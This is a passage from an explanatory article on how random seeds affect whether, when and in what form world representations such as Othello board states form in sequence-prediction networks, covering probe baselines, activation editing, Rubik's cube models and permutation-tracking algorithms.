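# Seed-to-seed variation in whether and when world representations form

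## What a random seed changes, and how to tell that a world representation has formed

A neural network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can form an internal record of the situation behind the sequence, called a world representation. For example, a network trained only on the moves of a board game may learn to represent the position on the board. The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so training again with a different seed produces a different network. Seed-to-seed variation is how much these random differences affect whether a world representation forms, when it forms during training, and what form it takes inside the network.

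The usual example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip colour. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each game as a list of squares. They trained an eight-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models, on these lists. Its only task was next-token prediction, which here meant assigning a probability to each square as the next move, given the moves so far. They did not give it the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, its top guess was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

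After each move, every layer of this network outputs a list of 512 numbers, its activations. The world state is the true condition of the process that generates the sequence, which here means whether each square is empty, black or white. Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain the world state by using probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to recover a quantity from the activations of a frozen model. Researchers run many games through the network, pair each set of activations with the true board, fit the probe on most of the pairs and score it on the rest. The best probe, a small two-layer network, got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe at the same layer of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as changed. The network's predictions shifted to the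 legal moves of the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This showed that the network was using the board information in its activations, which a probe score alone could not have shown.

### Where the chance comes in

A run is one complete training of one model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in a run. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the training examples. Some methods add more randomness on purpose, such as dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, or random cropping and flipping of images. The hardware also adds some, because fast numerical libraries carry out their operations in an order that varies from one execution to the next, and rounding then makes the results differ very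 slightly. No seed controls this variation. A researcher can only turn it off, which Summers and Dinneen estimate slows the library they tested by about 15%. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), two runs with every other source of randomness fixed came out identical on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor their weights diverged within 100 steps.

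Summers and Dinneen separated the sources of variation in image classifiers that reached about 90% accuracy. They gave each source its own seed, then varied one seed over 100 runs while holding the others constant. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.23 percentage points. Varying only the data order gave 0.25, varying only the hardware gave 0.22, and varying everything at once gave 0.26. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add up and the combined standard deviation would be near 0.47. Their explanation is that training is unstable, so any disturbance grows until it has produced the full spread. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 10.42 percentage points. Both ended near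 90%, but repeating the experiment with other weights produced roughly as much final variation as any other source.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found the same pattern in image classifiers with 4,000 runs per condition, but only when training ran its full length. In short runs of four passes over the data, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when all sources varied together. The sources may therefore differ in how much they affect something that happens early in training. All these figures measure final accuracy or agreement between predictions, so they don't show whether the starting weights or the data order has more influence on when a board representation appears.

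Studies of language models differ in what they vary between runs. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs with different starting weights and one fixed data seed. The mean perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046, and the headline result came from the worst of the five runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) changed the starting weights and the data together. Their software also shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so their runs differ in the sequences themselves as well as in their order. From here on, "seed" means the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data, and "repeats" are runs that differ only in seed.

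### Presence, onset and form

The random seed might affect a world representation's presence, onset, or form. Presence is whether a run ends with a decodable world state. A state is decodable if a probe recovers it on new data clearly better than it could from suitable baselines. Onset is the training step at which a chosen measure first passes a fixed threshold. Form is how and where the network computes and stores the state: the algorithm, the layer, and the directions in activation space.

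An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher trains an Othello model four times, for 60,000 steps each time, changing only the seed, and fits probes to each trained model.

| Run | Final probe accuracy | First checkpoint at 0.90 or above | Where the probe works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | step 30,000 | layer 5, linear probe suffices |
| B | 0.98 | step 30,000 | layer 7, nonlinear probe only |
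| C | 0.98 | step 50,000 | layer 5, linear probe suffices |
| D | 0.81 | never | nowhere clearly above baseline |

A world representation forms in runs A, B and C but not in D. It forms at the same time in A and B and later in C, and it takes the same form in A and C but a different one in B. A researcher would therefore mistake A and C for the same result by looking only at the end of training, or A and B by looking only at the timing. The average final accuracy of 0.94 doesn't describe any of the four runs.

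Runs that fail to train complicate the count of how often a world representation forms. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7; the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separated the failures by prediction quality alone, before computing any measure of interpretability, and kept all eight runs in the table. This is also a good rule for studying whether a world representation is present. A run whose training broke down and a run that predicts well without a decodable world state both count as absences, but for different reasons, and dropping the broken runs without saying so makes the representation look more dependable than it is.

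### Measuring onset from checkpoints

Researchers do not fit a probe at every training step. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, fit a fresh probe to each, and take as the onset the first checkpoint whose score reaches the threshold. The result therefore depends on the threshold and on the spacing of the checkpoints as well as on the run. Here are runs A and C again, still invented, with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps:

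| Step | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Run C | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.80, both runs have their onset at step 20,000, so the seed appears to make no difference. At 0.90 the onsets are 30,000 and 50,000, a gap of 20,000 steps. At 0.97 they are 50,000 and 60,000, a gap of 10,000. If the researcher had saved checkpoints only every 30,000 steps, the gap at 0.90 would grow to 30,000, because C's onset would be recorded at the last checkpoint, and the gap at 0.97 would disappear. Depending on the threshold and checkpoint spacing, the apparent effect of the seed on the same two runs ranges from nothing to half the length of training.

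Checkpoints are often unevenly spaced. The Pythia language models that van der Wal and colleagues retrained have checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A run that crosses a threshold at step 990 gets an onset of 1,000, and one that crosses at step 1,010 gets 2,000, so a true difference of 20 steps becomes one of 1,000. Two runs that cross at 1,010 and 1,990 get the same onset. Reporting an interval ("between 1,000 and 2,000") would be more accurate than reporting a single step, and onsets that differ by no more than the checkpoint spacing are weak evidence that the runs differ at all.

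The choice of time axis also affects how large the variation between seeds looks. On a linear axis that runs to 100,000 steps, onsets at 30,000 and 50,000 steps are a fifth of the width apart. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000, they are less than a twentieth apart. Onsets at 300 and 500 steps are equally far apart on the logarithmic axis, because they have the same ratio, but are too close to distinguish on the linear one. A linear axis is better for showing how much extra training a late run needs, and a logarithmic axis for showing how many times longer it takes. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, also measures relative differences. It is 0.35 for both pairs, but only 0.10 for onsets at 130,000 and 150,000 steps, even though they are 20,000 steps apart, like the first pair.

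### Why a probe score needs a baseline

All of this depends on the probe's score being meaningful. Li and colleagues' probe got about three quarters of the squares right on a network with random weights, while always guessing "empty" would have got a little over half. Random layers still pass on some information about the input moves, and a probe can pick that up. An onset threshold of 0.70 would therefore put the onset at step 0 in every run.

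*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why the effect can be large. A wide layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input. A linear probe fits a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth quantity. The paper's simulation scrambled two coordinates with 256 random cosine functions and fed the result to a small network. At a width of about 100, a linear probe on the untrained network recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) close to 1.

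Real networks need not reach that limit. On DINOv3, an image model with 768 activations per image, Kutluozen and colleagues recovered the positions of drawn figures with an R² of 0.88 after training. The untrained version gave 0.33 when they fixed the probe's penalty on large weights in advance and 0.66 when they tuned it. Training clearly improved recovery, but how much it seems to help depends on how carefully one fits the probe to the untrained baseline. The argument about width carries over to Othello, but these numbers do not, because DINOv3 does not predict sequences.

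In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained the small network both with and without a penalty on large weights. The linear probe gave an R² of 1.000 in both cases. But when they predicted the activations from the coordinates instead, the coordinates explained 99% of the variance with the penalty and 78% without it. Two networks can therefore have the same probe score even though the state accounts for quite different shares of their activity, and comparing repeats by probe accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

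The raw input can also be a harder baseline to beat than an untrained network. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks on Othello and simplified variants of it, then fitted the same probes to the trained network, an untrained one and the raw list of moves. Their score is 0 for always guessing each square's most common content and 1 for a perfect reading. In one variant, discs never flip and a player may place a disc next to any of their own. A linear probe scored 0.988 on both the trained network and the raw moves, but 0.581 on the untrained network. Without the raw-move score, the gap between the two networks would look like strong evidence that training built a representation of the board. In another variant without flips, a disc's colour depends only on its square, and every probe scored 1.000, even on the untrained network. The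 untrained network was the stronger baseline in a world of moving discs rendered as rows of pixels, where a nonlinear probe scored 0.885 on the raw input, 0.945 on the untrained network and 0.973 on the trained one. Since either baseline can be the stronger, a careful study needs both.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a general procedure. The floor is the score that simple facts about the input already allow, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. Garg then rescales the probe's score to the range between them:

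(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple facts, and 1 that it recovers everything recoverable.

Garg applied this to the Othello-GPT network that Li and colleagues released. The ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that leave out the flipping of discs. A classifier given only the square and the move number was 62% accurate. Adding who had placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raised the floor to 80%. A linear probe for black, white or empty scored 74%, which is below the floor and rescales to −0.30. A nonlinear probe scored 89%, which is 45% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. When the labels were instead relative to the player about to move (mine, theirs or empty), a linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, which is 92%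 of the way.

So the network does represent the effect of the flips, in the relative labelling, and the original claim still holds. But the linear black-and-white score can't be used as evidence for it. Li and colleagues themselves called their linear probes poor. The best of these scored 79.6%, about level with Garg's floor, while their nonlinear probe scored 98.3%, far above it. Garg's probe scores are probably somewhat low, because Garg fitted the probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. The floor could rise too, if the summary included guesses at likely flips.

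In work on seeds, the probe's target therefore has to be right before anyone counts how many runs formed a representation. A researcher who trained ten Othello models and fitted only linear black-and-white probes might report ten absences when all ten models had a representation. The threshold for onset should also lie above the floor. In the invented example, the 0.80 threshold made runs A and C look simultaneous. In Othello, knowing who placed which disc is enough to score 80%, so that threshold could mark the point at which a network has recorded the placements but none of the flips. Each run's checkpoint at step 0 is its own untrained network, and van der Wal and colleagues use probes on these checkpoints as their random reference.

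### Three kinds of repeat

"Mean over several seeds" in a paper on probes can refer to three kinds of repetition, so readers have to check which one the researchers used. They may have kept the network fixed and retrained the probe from new starting weights or on a new split of the data, in which case the spread measures how consistent the probe's results are for the same network. They may have kept both the network and the probe fixed and scored them on redrawn sets of games, in which case the spread measures how much the score depends on the particular games. Or they may have retrained the network itself, which is the only one of the three that measures seed-to-seed variation in world representations.

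The three are easy to confuse because all of them are reported as a number after a plus-or-minus sign. Garg's interval for the nonlinear probe with relative labels, 98.0% to 98.9%, comes from resampling test games on one released network. This is a sound way to check whether the score is a fluke of the test set, but it doesn't measure how the score would differ for a second Othello-GPT.

Li and colleagues are less clear about what they reran. In an appendix on probe accuracy, they report running "the same experiment for 100 times with different random seeds" and give standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.10 percentage points. They do not say that they retrained Othello-GPT. They probably refitted only the probes, since they would likely have mentioned training the model 100 times on 20 million games each. If so, the figures show that probe accuracy depends little on the probe's seed, but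 not whether Othello-GPT would have formed the same board representation if trained from another seed.

Retraining a model can change a probe's score much more than refitting the probe does. On standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that refitting a linear probe moved its score by at most 0.0007, while retraining the model gave a standard deviation of 0.003. Mistaking the variation from refitting for the effect of the seed would understate that effect several times over. A retrained model also needs a newly fitted probe, because its activations will generally store the state along different directions and the old probe would fail on them. The spread between retrained models therefore always includes some noise from the probe. Fitting several probes to each network and scoring them all on the same test games shows how much.

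## Othello and a moving-disc world retrained from three seeds

Brodjian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a world representation forms in every run. They trained networks from three seeds in each of ten environments, four of them versions of Othello and six versions of Rayworld, their world of moving discs. Every network is an eight-block transformer with about 25 million parameters and the same design as Othello-GPT. Only the input and output layers differ between Othello and Rayworld. Because the rest of the network and the tests stay the same, the effect of changing the seed can be compared directly with the effect of changing the environment.

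The Othello versions vary two rules, placement and flipping. Under standard placement, a new disc must trap a line of opposing discs, while under adjacent placement it may go next to any disc of the player's own colour. Flipping is either on or off. Both rules affect how much work it takes to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. A standard move flips 2.2 discs on average, and a move under adjacent placement flips 0.27. With flipping off, a disc keeps its first colour for the whole game.

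In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area for 40 frames. An observer at one end looks out along a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing. Each frame is therefore a row of 128 numbers, and the network has to predict the next row. It never receives the discs' positions. Distance affects only how many rays a disc covers and whether one disc hides the other. The world state is eight numbers that give the position and velocity of both discs. Four of the other versions use larger discs, seen through 128, 16, 8 or 5 rays. In the last version, called blink, a disc vanishes for 1 to 12 frames at a time, so the network has to keep track of its position while it is invisible.

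The main run in each environment used seed 0 and lasted 780,000 steps, or about 11 passes through 18 million sequences. Brodjian and colleagues trained two more networks from seeds 1 and 2 for 512,000 steps and compared them with the main run's checkpoint at the same step. They do not say whether the seed sets the order of the data as well as the starting weights.

### Scoring a probe and scoring an edit

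Their measure of decodability is Probe Skill:

Probe Skill = 1 − (probe's error / error of a fixed guess)

For Othello, the probe labels each square mine, theirs or empty. The error is the share of squares it gets wrong, and the fixed guess is each square's most common label. For Rayworld, the error is squared distance and the fixed guess is the average state, so Probe Skill equals R² on new data.

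Probe Skill doesn't show whether the network uses the state, so Brodjian and colleagues also changed the state in a real simulator, edited the network's activations to match, and checked whether the network's next prediction changed to the simulator's new output. An Othello edit recolours one disc after 20 moves, and a Rayworld edit moves one disc to a random free position.

They changed the activations in three ways. Pseudoinverse injection takes the smallest change that would shift a linear probe's reading to the edited state and multiplies it by an adjustable strength. Gradient steering adjusts the activations in 100 small steps until a nonlinear probe reads the edited state, then does the same at each later layer. The inverse map is a small network trained to produce activations from a state, the reverse of what a probe does, and its output replaces the activations at one layer. It can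 work even where the probes give no usable direction for changing the activations.

Two scores describe the result. The Edit Index covers only the squares or rays that the edit ought to change:

Edit Index = (distance to old output − distance to new output) / (distance to old output + distance to new output)

The old output is what the simulator produces without the edit, and the new output is what it produces with it. Both distances are measured from the network's edited prediction. A prediction 0.18 from the old output and 0.02 from the new one scores (0.18 − 0.02) / (0.18 + 0.02), or +0.8. The scale runs from −1, a perfect match to the old output, to +1, a perfect match to the new one.

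Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit / error without the edit)

Both errors are measured against the new output, so 0 means the edit was no better than leaving the network alone. The second score is necessary because an edit can change the right squares and spoil the others. In one test with adjacent placement and no flips, the inverse map reached an Edit Index of +0.65 but an Edit Fidelity of only 0.08. Brodjian and colleagues count an editing method as successful if it reaches at least +0.4 on the Edit Index and 0.25 on Edit Fidelity.

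### Decoding varied very little, and editing sometimes varied a lot

The scores below come from the main run at 780,000 steps. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the three seeds at 512,000 steps.

| Othello rules | Probe Skill, linear | Edit Index, pseudoinverse injection | Edit Index, gradient steering | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 (0.003) | +0.82 (0.015) | +0.83 (0.012) | +0.81 (0.034) |
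| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 (0.000) | +0.35 (0.245) | −0.06 (0.073) | +0.66 (0.028) |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 (0.001) | −0.23 (0.196) | −0.96 (0.005) | −0.03 (0.422) |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 (0.000) | −0.95 (0.001) | −0.97 (0.002) | −0.93 (0.026) |

Across the three seeds, Probe Skill had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 in all ten environments, for both linear and nonlinear probes. In standard Othello, the linear probe scored 0.975, while the same probe on the raw moves, the stronger baseline, scored 0.792. The spread between seeds is about a sixtieth of that gap, so all three runs ended up with a decodable board.

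Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured 0.003. Even at six times, it would be a tenth of the gap to the baseline. A rare failure is harder to rule out. If one seed in four never formed the board, all three runs would still form it 42% of the time.

The Rayworld scores are just as stable, but some of them are much weaker evidence that a world representation is present. With 8 rays, a linear probe scored 0.886 on the trained network and 0.883 on an untrained one, so a repeatable score mostly reflects what any network of this design passes on from its input. Blink is a better test because the network has to remember a hidden disc. All three runs learned to do this, and training raised the linear score from 0.608 to 0.907, with a standard deviation of 0.002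 between seeds.

Brodjian and colleagues propose a theory to explain editing that may also explain why presence is so stable here. It uses the causal state, a term from computational mechanics for the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Two histories share a causal state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows. In standard Othello, most differences between boards eventually affect which moves are legal, so the causal state should be close to the board itself. The main run had closed 99% of the gap between a constant guess and perfect prediction. Any run that predicts this well almost has to track the board in some way, whatever its seed. The theory does not predict when in training the board appears, and it allows the network to store the board in different ways.

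Where editing worked, it was almost as stable as decoding, and no successful method had a standard deviation above 0.034 on the Edit Index. Methods that failed completely were also stable. For example, gradient steering with adjacent placement and no flips scored −0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The large spreads, from about 0.2 to 0.4, all came from methods that failed under adjacent placement and moved the prediction part of the way, or did so in only some runs.

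The spread between seeds also helps in judging results from a single run. In another Rayworld experiment, Brodjian and colleagues made an 8-ray network commit to a state before it received the viewpoint of the next frame. The Edit Index for pseudoinverse injection rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The spread between seeds for the ordinary 8-ray network was only 0.022, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, unless the new training method is much more sensitive to the seed. The result for adjacent placement with flips is less certain. Pseudoinverse injection seems to beat gradient steering there by 0.41, but one of the two results has a standard deviation of 0.245, so another seed could easily have produced a much smaller difference.

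### How choosing the settings widens the spread

Much of the large spread comes from how Brodjian and colleagues picked the settings for each editing method. On Othello, pseudoinverse injection has 108 settings, one for each combination of nine places in the network and 12 strengths. For each seed, they tried all 108 and reported the highest Edit Index among the settings with an Edit Fidelity of at least 0. If no setting reached 0, they reported the setting with the highest fidelity.

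This rule can turn a tiny difference between networks into a large difference between scores. Suppose two networks are each tested with a strong edit and a weaker one. On the first network, the strong edit has an index of +0.35 and a fidelity of 0.01, so it qualifies and the reported score is +0.35. On the second, the same edit has an index of +0.34 and a fidelity of −0.01, so it doesn't qualify, and the reported score is the weaker edit's index of −0.10. The networks respond almost identically, but their reported scores are 0.45 apart. This rarely happens with a method that works well, because its fidelity is far above the cutoff.

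Changing only the rule for picking the setting can change a single network's score this much. With adjacent placement and flips, pseudoinverse injection scored +0.35 on the main run under the usual rule. It scored +0.03 on the same network when Brodjian and colleagues instead picked the setting with the highest fidelity.

They also repeated the seed comparison with each method fixed at the main run's setting. For pseudoinverse injection, the standard deviations of 0.245 and 0.196 fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, so most of that spread came from choosing the setting again for each seed. For the inverse map with adjacent placement and no flips, the standard deviation fell only from 0.422 to 0.32. About three quarters of the spread remained, so in this case the networks themselves do seem to differ.

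One possible reason is that this inverse map is fragile even on a single network. It fails to edit when fitted to positions from all stages of the game. Fitted only to positions after move 20, it reaches +0.86 at that move and works at nearby even-numbered moves, but fails at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. The network seems to store colours differently depending on whose turn it is, so a single map for the whole game has to fit both players' turns. Whether it can do so well enough to work could depend on details that vary with the seed. This remains a guess, because Brodjian and colleagues do not report the single-move map for the other two seeds.

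Fidelity can also vary for reasons unrelated to selection. With adjacent placement and flips, the inverse map did best at the same layer in all three runs, with an Edit Index of 0.62 (standard deviation 0.03), but its fidelity ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. The edit pushed the affected squares about equally far in each run but did more damage elsewhere in some runs. It still met both requirements for success in every run.

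Refitting the linear probe on several of these networks changed the Edit Index for pseudoinverse injection by at most 0.016. That is about as large as the standard deviation between seeds in standard Othello, 0.015, so for this method there is no clear sign that the seed matters once editing works. Brodjian and colleagues did not refit the nonlinear probes used for gradient steering.

The fixed-setting figures are the better measure of how differently the networks behave. Brodjian and colleagues kept the larger figures in their main seed table because those figures show how much the published score might change if someone reran the whole procedure, including the search for settings.

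The experiments provide less evidence about whether the representation takes the same form across seeds. In the main standard Othello run, the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth blocks. When Brodjian and colleagues prevented the last two blocks from attending to earlier moves, the prediction loss rose by only 0.013 nats (the unit of that loss), compared with more than 0.258 when the restriction began at the fifth block or earlier. The network seems to assemble the board by about the fifth block and then work out the legal moves from it. Brodjian and colleagues give this layer-by-layer account for only one run, but they have released the weights of the other seeds, so others could check whether the board is represented at the same depth in those.

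### The 100 repeats in the original Othello paper

The 100 repeats that Li and colleagues report probably repeat only the fitting of the probes. This fits the aim given in their appendix, which was to rule out chance as the explanation for differences in probe accuracy. The computing time that retraining would need also suggests this. The appendix covers networks trained on two sets of games, so retraining each 100 times would mean training 200 networks. Brodjian and colleagues needed 19 to 26 hours on one graphics card for each Othello network of this design. At that rate, 200 networks would take roughly 4,000 to 5,000 hours, although Li and colleagues may have trained theirs for less time.

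Always guessing "empty" gets 47% of squares wrong, so the 0.003 standard deviation in Probe Skill between retrained networks corresponds to at most about 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. The shift of up to 0.0007 from refitting a probe corresponds to about 0.03 points. The standard deviations that Li and colleagues report, 0.03 to 0.10 points, lie between these two values, so their size does not show whether they come from retraining networks or refitting probes.

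Either way, their comparison between probes holds, because the best linear and nonlinear probes differed by almost 19 percentage points, far too much to be due to chance in the fitting. But the three training runs by Brodjian and colleagues are better evidence than 100 refits of a probe about whether another Othello-GPT would form a board representation.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT more than once, on different data. The lowest nonlinear probe error was 9.4% for a network trained on about 112,000 championship games and 1.7% for one trained on random games. Probes could decode the board from both networks, which suggests that the result does not depend on one set of games. But any change of seed coincided with the change of data, so the difference in error cannot be used to estimate the seed's effect.

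### Five runs for each Rubik's cube network

A study of Rubik's cubes has more runs but reports less about how their representations vary. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cubes. The network reads the colours of a scrambled cube and predicts a shortest sequence of moves that solves it. The world state is the colour of every square after each move, which the network has to work out because the input gives only the starting colours.

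They compared three ways of training. The first used only the moves. The second trained the network to predict the colours after random moves, then trained it on solutions. The third trained it on colours and solutions together. For each main configuration and cube size, they trained five networks from different seeds. Only the networks trained on moves alone test whether a world representation forms without direct instruction, as in Othello.

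Linear probes recovered the colours more accurately from the networks trained directly on them. Gupta and colleagues then used the probe directions to replace one cube state with another in the activations. They picked pairs of states with no good next move in common and counted how often the network's top-ranked move became a good move for the substituted state. The substitution also worked better in the networks trained on colours, for both cube sizes.

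These results support a difference between training methods, but they can't show how consistent the runs are. Gupta and colleagues report probe accuracy as an average over seeds, which could hide a failed run, and they give no spread between seeds for the interventions. They avoided one problem that affected the Othello figures by choosing a single intervention setting for each cube size and using it for all three training methods.

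They do report a spread for how well the networks solve cubes, which measures behaviour and not world state. On the 3×3×3 cube, before any reinforcement learning and with half the training data, mean accuracy was 14.7% for networks trained on moves alone (standard deviation 0.36 percentage points), 25.7% for those trained on colours and solutions together (0.34), and 23.5% for those trained on colours first (1.21). Differences between seeds are therefore small compared with the benefit of training on the colours.

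On the 2×2×2 cube, the seed mattered more. After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the networks for solving the cube, those that had started on moves alone found a shortest solution for 8.0% of scrambles, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points (a coefficient of variation of 0.35). Those that had trained on colours first found one for 18.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points (a coefficient of variation of 0.09).

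The moves-only networks may have varied because some had formed a better record of the cube than others. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between probe accuracy and the benefit of reinforcement learning across 41 models of the 2×2×2 cube. But those models differed in how much they had trained on colours, and the link may not hold among networks that differ only in seed. Checking this would take a probe score for each of the five runs.

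### Why similar features across architectures are not a seed test

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, BART, T5 and Mistral, on Othello and asked whether they represent the game in similar ways. They ran the same games through two models and recorded each model's last-layer activations. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measured the cosine similarity between the mapped and actual activations, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. They fitted the map once with the matching positions supplied and once without.

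The seven pairs scored between 69% and 97%. Every pair consists of two different architectures, so Yuan and Søgaard did not test whether two GPT-2 networks with different seeds would be at least as similar. They may well be, since they would have more in common. Without that comparison, the 93% between GPT-2 and BART doesn't show how much of their difference comes from the architecture and how much from the seed. If two GPT-2 runs also scored 93%, the change of architecture would have added nothing to the variation from the seed, whereas if they scored 99%, most of the difference would come from the architecture.

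The similarity may not come mainly from the board, either. For this comparison, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, the models' top guess was illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so they were far from tracking the board reliably. Two models can also resemble each other because both respond to the latest move or the number of moves so far. Comparing untrained models in the same way would show how much similarity the inputs create by themselves.

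The scores also depend on how the map is fitted. For BART and T5 on championship games, the similarity was 69% with matching positions supplied and 85% without them. That 16-point difference is large enough to hide a considerable effect of the seed. A proper seed test would train one architecture several times, fit maps between the repeats, and use the result as the reference for comparisons across architectures. It would also show whether the repeats store the same information in directions that a linear map can line up.

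### What comparisons late in training leave open

The evidence from Othello and Rayworld bears on whether world representations form, not when. Brodjian and colleagues compared their three seeds only at 512,000 steps, after about seven passes through the data. By then the networks had mostly settled. Apart from the unstable cases, the average Edit Index over the seeds was within 0.05 of the main run's value at 780,000 steps. Two runs could have the same Probe Skill at 512,000 steps even if the board became readable at step 20,000 in one and step 400,000 in the other.

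None of these four studies plots board-probe accuracy by checkpoint for several seeds. The closest are curves by Gupta and colleagues, which show probe accuracy rising with the amount of training on cube colours. On the 2×2×2 cube, accuracy rose from 0.39 with no such training to 0.75 after five passes through an eighth of the available data. Each setting has one model, and the network was trained directly on the state being probed, so the curves don't show when a representation appears without direct training or how much that timing varies between seeds.

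## Permutation tracking: the same state computed in two ways

The repeats of Othello and Rayworld left open whether networks with different seeds compute the world state in the same way. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examined this with a simpler task. (Belinda Li, the first author, is not the Li of the Othello paper.) A transformer reads a sequence of reorderings of three or five objects and has to give their current order after each one. Each network learned one of two algorithms, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one it learned.

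Li, Guo and Andreas chose reordering because many other tracking tasks, such as working out whether a long formula of ands and ors is true, are equivalent to keeping track of five objects. For each number of objects, they generated a million different sequences of 100 reorderings and trained networks on 90% of them for 20 passes. Most of the networks started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text.

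Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks are trained to output the world state, the order of the objects, after every step. Any run that trains successfully therefore ends with a decodable world state, though its form can still vary between runs.

### A three-object example

Suppose the objects start in the order ABC and the network reads four reorderings.

| Step | Reordering | Swaps needed | Order afterwards | Parity so far |
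|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap positions 2 and 3 | 1 | ACB | odd |
| 2 | Move the last object to the front | 2 | BAC | odd |
| 3 | Swap positions 1 and 3 | 1 | CAB | even |
| 4 | Move the last object to the front | 2 | BCA | even |

Parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps (ABC to CBA to CAB), so it leaves the parity unchanged, while a single swap reverses it. Three of the six possible orders are even (ABC, CAB and BCA) and three are odd (ACB, BAC and CBA). Knowing the parity therefore rules out half of the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.

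Parity is much easier to compute than the order of the objects, because it does not depend on which reordering came first:

parity of the current order = (number of odd reorderings so far) mod 2

If steps 1 and 2 in the table changed places, the result would be CBA instead of BAC, but both are odd.

### The associative algorithm

The most obvious method is to apply the reorderings one at a time, as in the table. A transformer has too few layers for this. If each layer applied one reordering, a 12-layer model would apply only 12 of the 100.

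The associative algorithm instead merges neighbouring reorderings, which it can do without knowing the order of the objects. In the example, steps 1 and 2 together have the same effect as swapping positions 1 and 2, and steps 3 and 4 the same effect as swapping positions 2 and 3. Merging these two results takes ABC to BAC and then to BCA, the correct final order. This takes two rounds of merging instead of four separate steps.

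The network does this at every position in the sequence at once. Let a(t) be the reordering at position t, and h(t, l) what the network stores at that position after layer l. Then

h(t, 0) = a(t)

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where the dot means applying the left reordering first and then the right one. Where t − 2^(l−1) is less than 1, there is nothing further back to merge and the stored value stays the same. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l reorderings, or of all of them if there have been fewer. The number of layers needed is log₂ t, rounded up, so 4 reorderings take two layers and 100 take seven.

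### The parity-associative algorithm

The second algorithm splits the answer into two parts. One part, e, is the parity, and the other, k, is whatever else the network needs to identify the order. In the version that Li, Guo and Andreas give,

e(t, 0) = parity of all reorderings up to t, and e(t, l) = e(t, l − 1)

k(t, 0) = a(t), and k(t, l) = comp(k(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1), k(t, l − 1))

The first line is an idealization, since a real network needs a few layers to compute parity. But that number does not grow with sequence length, because attention can access all earlier positions at once and count the odd reorderings. The second part is a tree of merges like the one in the associative algorithm, so it still needs about log₂ t layers.

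For three objects, the second part identifies which of three pairs an order belongs to. Near the last layer of these networks, the activations for the six orders form a triangular prism. One direction separates even orders from odd ones, and at right angles to it there are three clusters, each containing one even and one odd order. A network might pair ABC with BAC, CAB with ACB, and BCA with CBA. If the order is in the BCA/CBA pair and its parity is even, it must be BCA.

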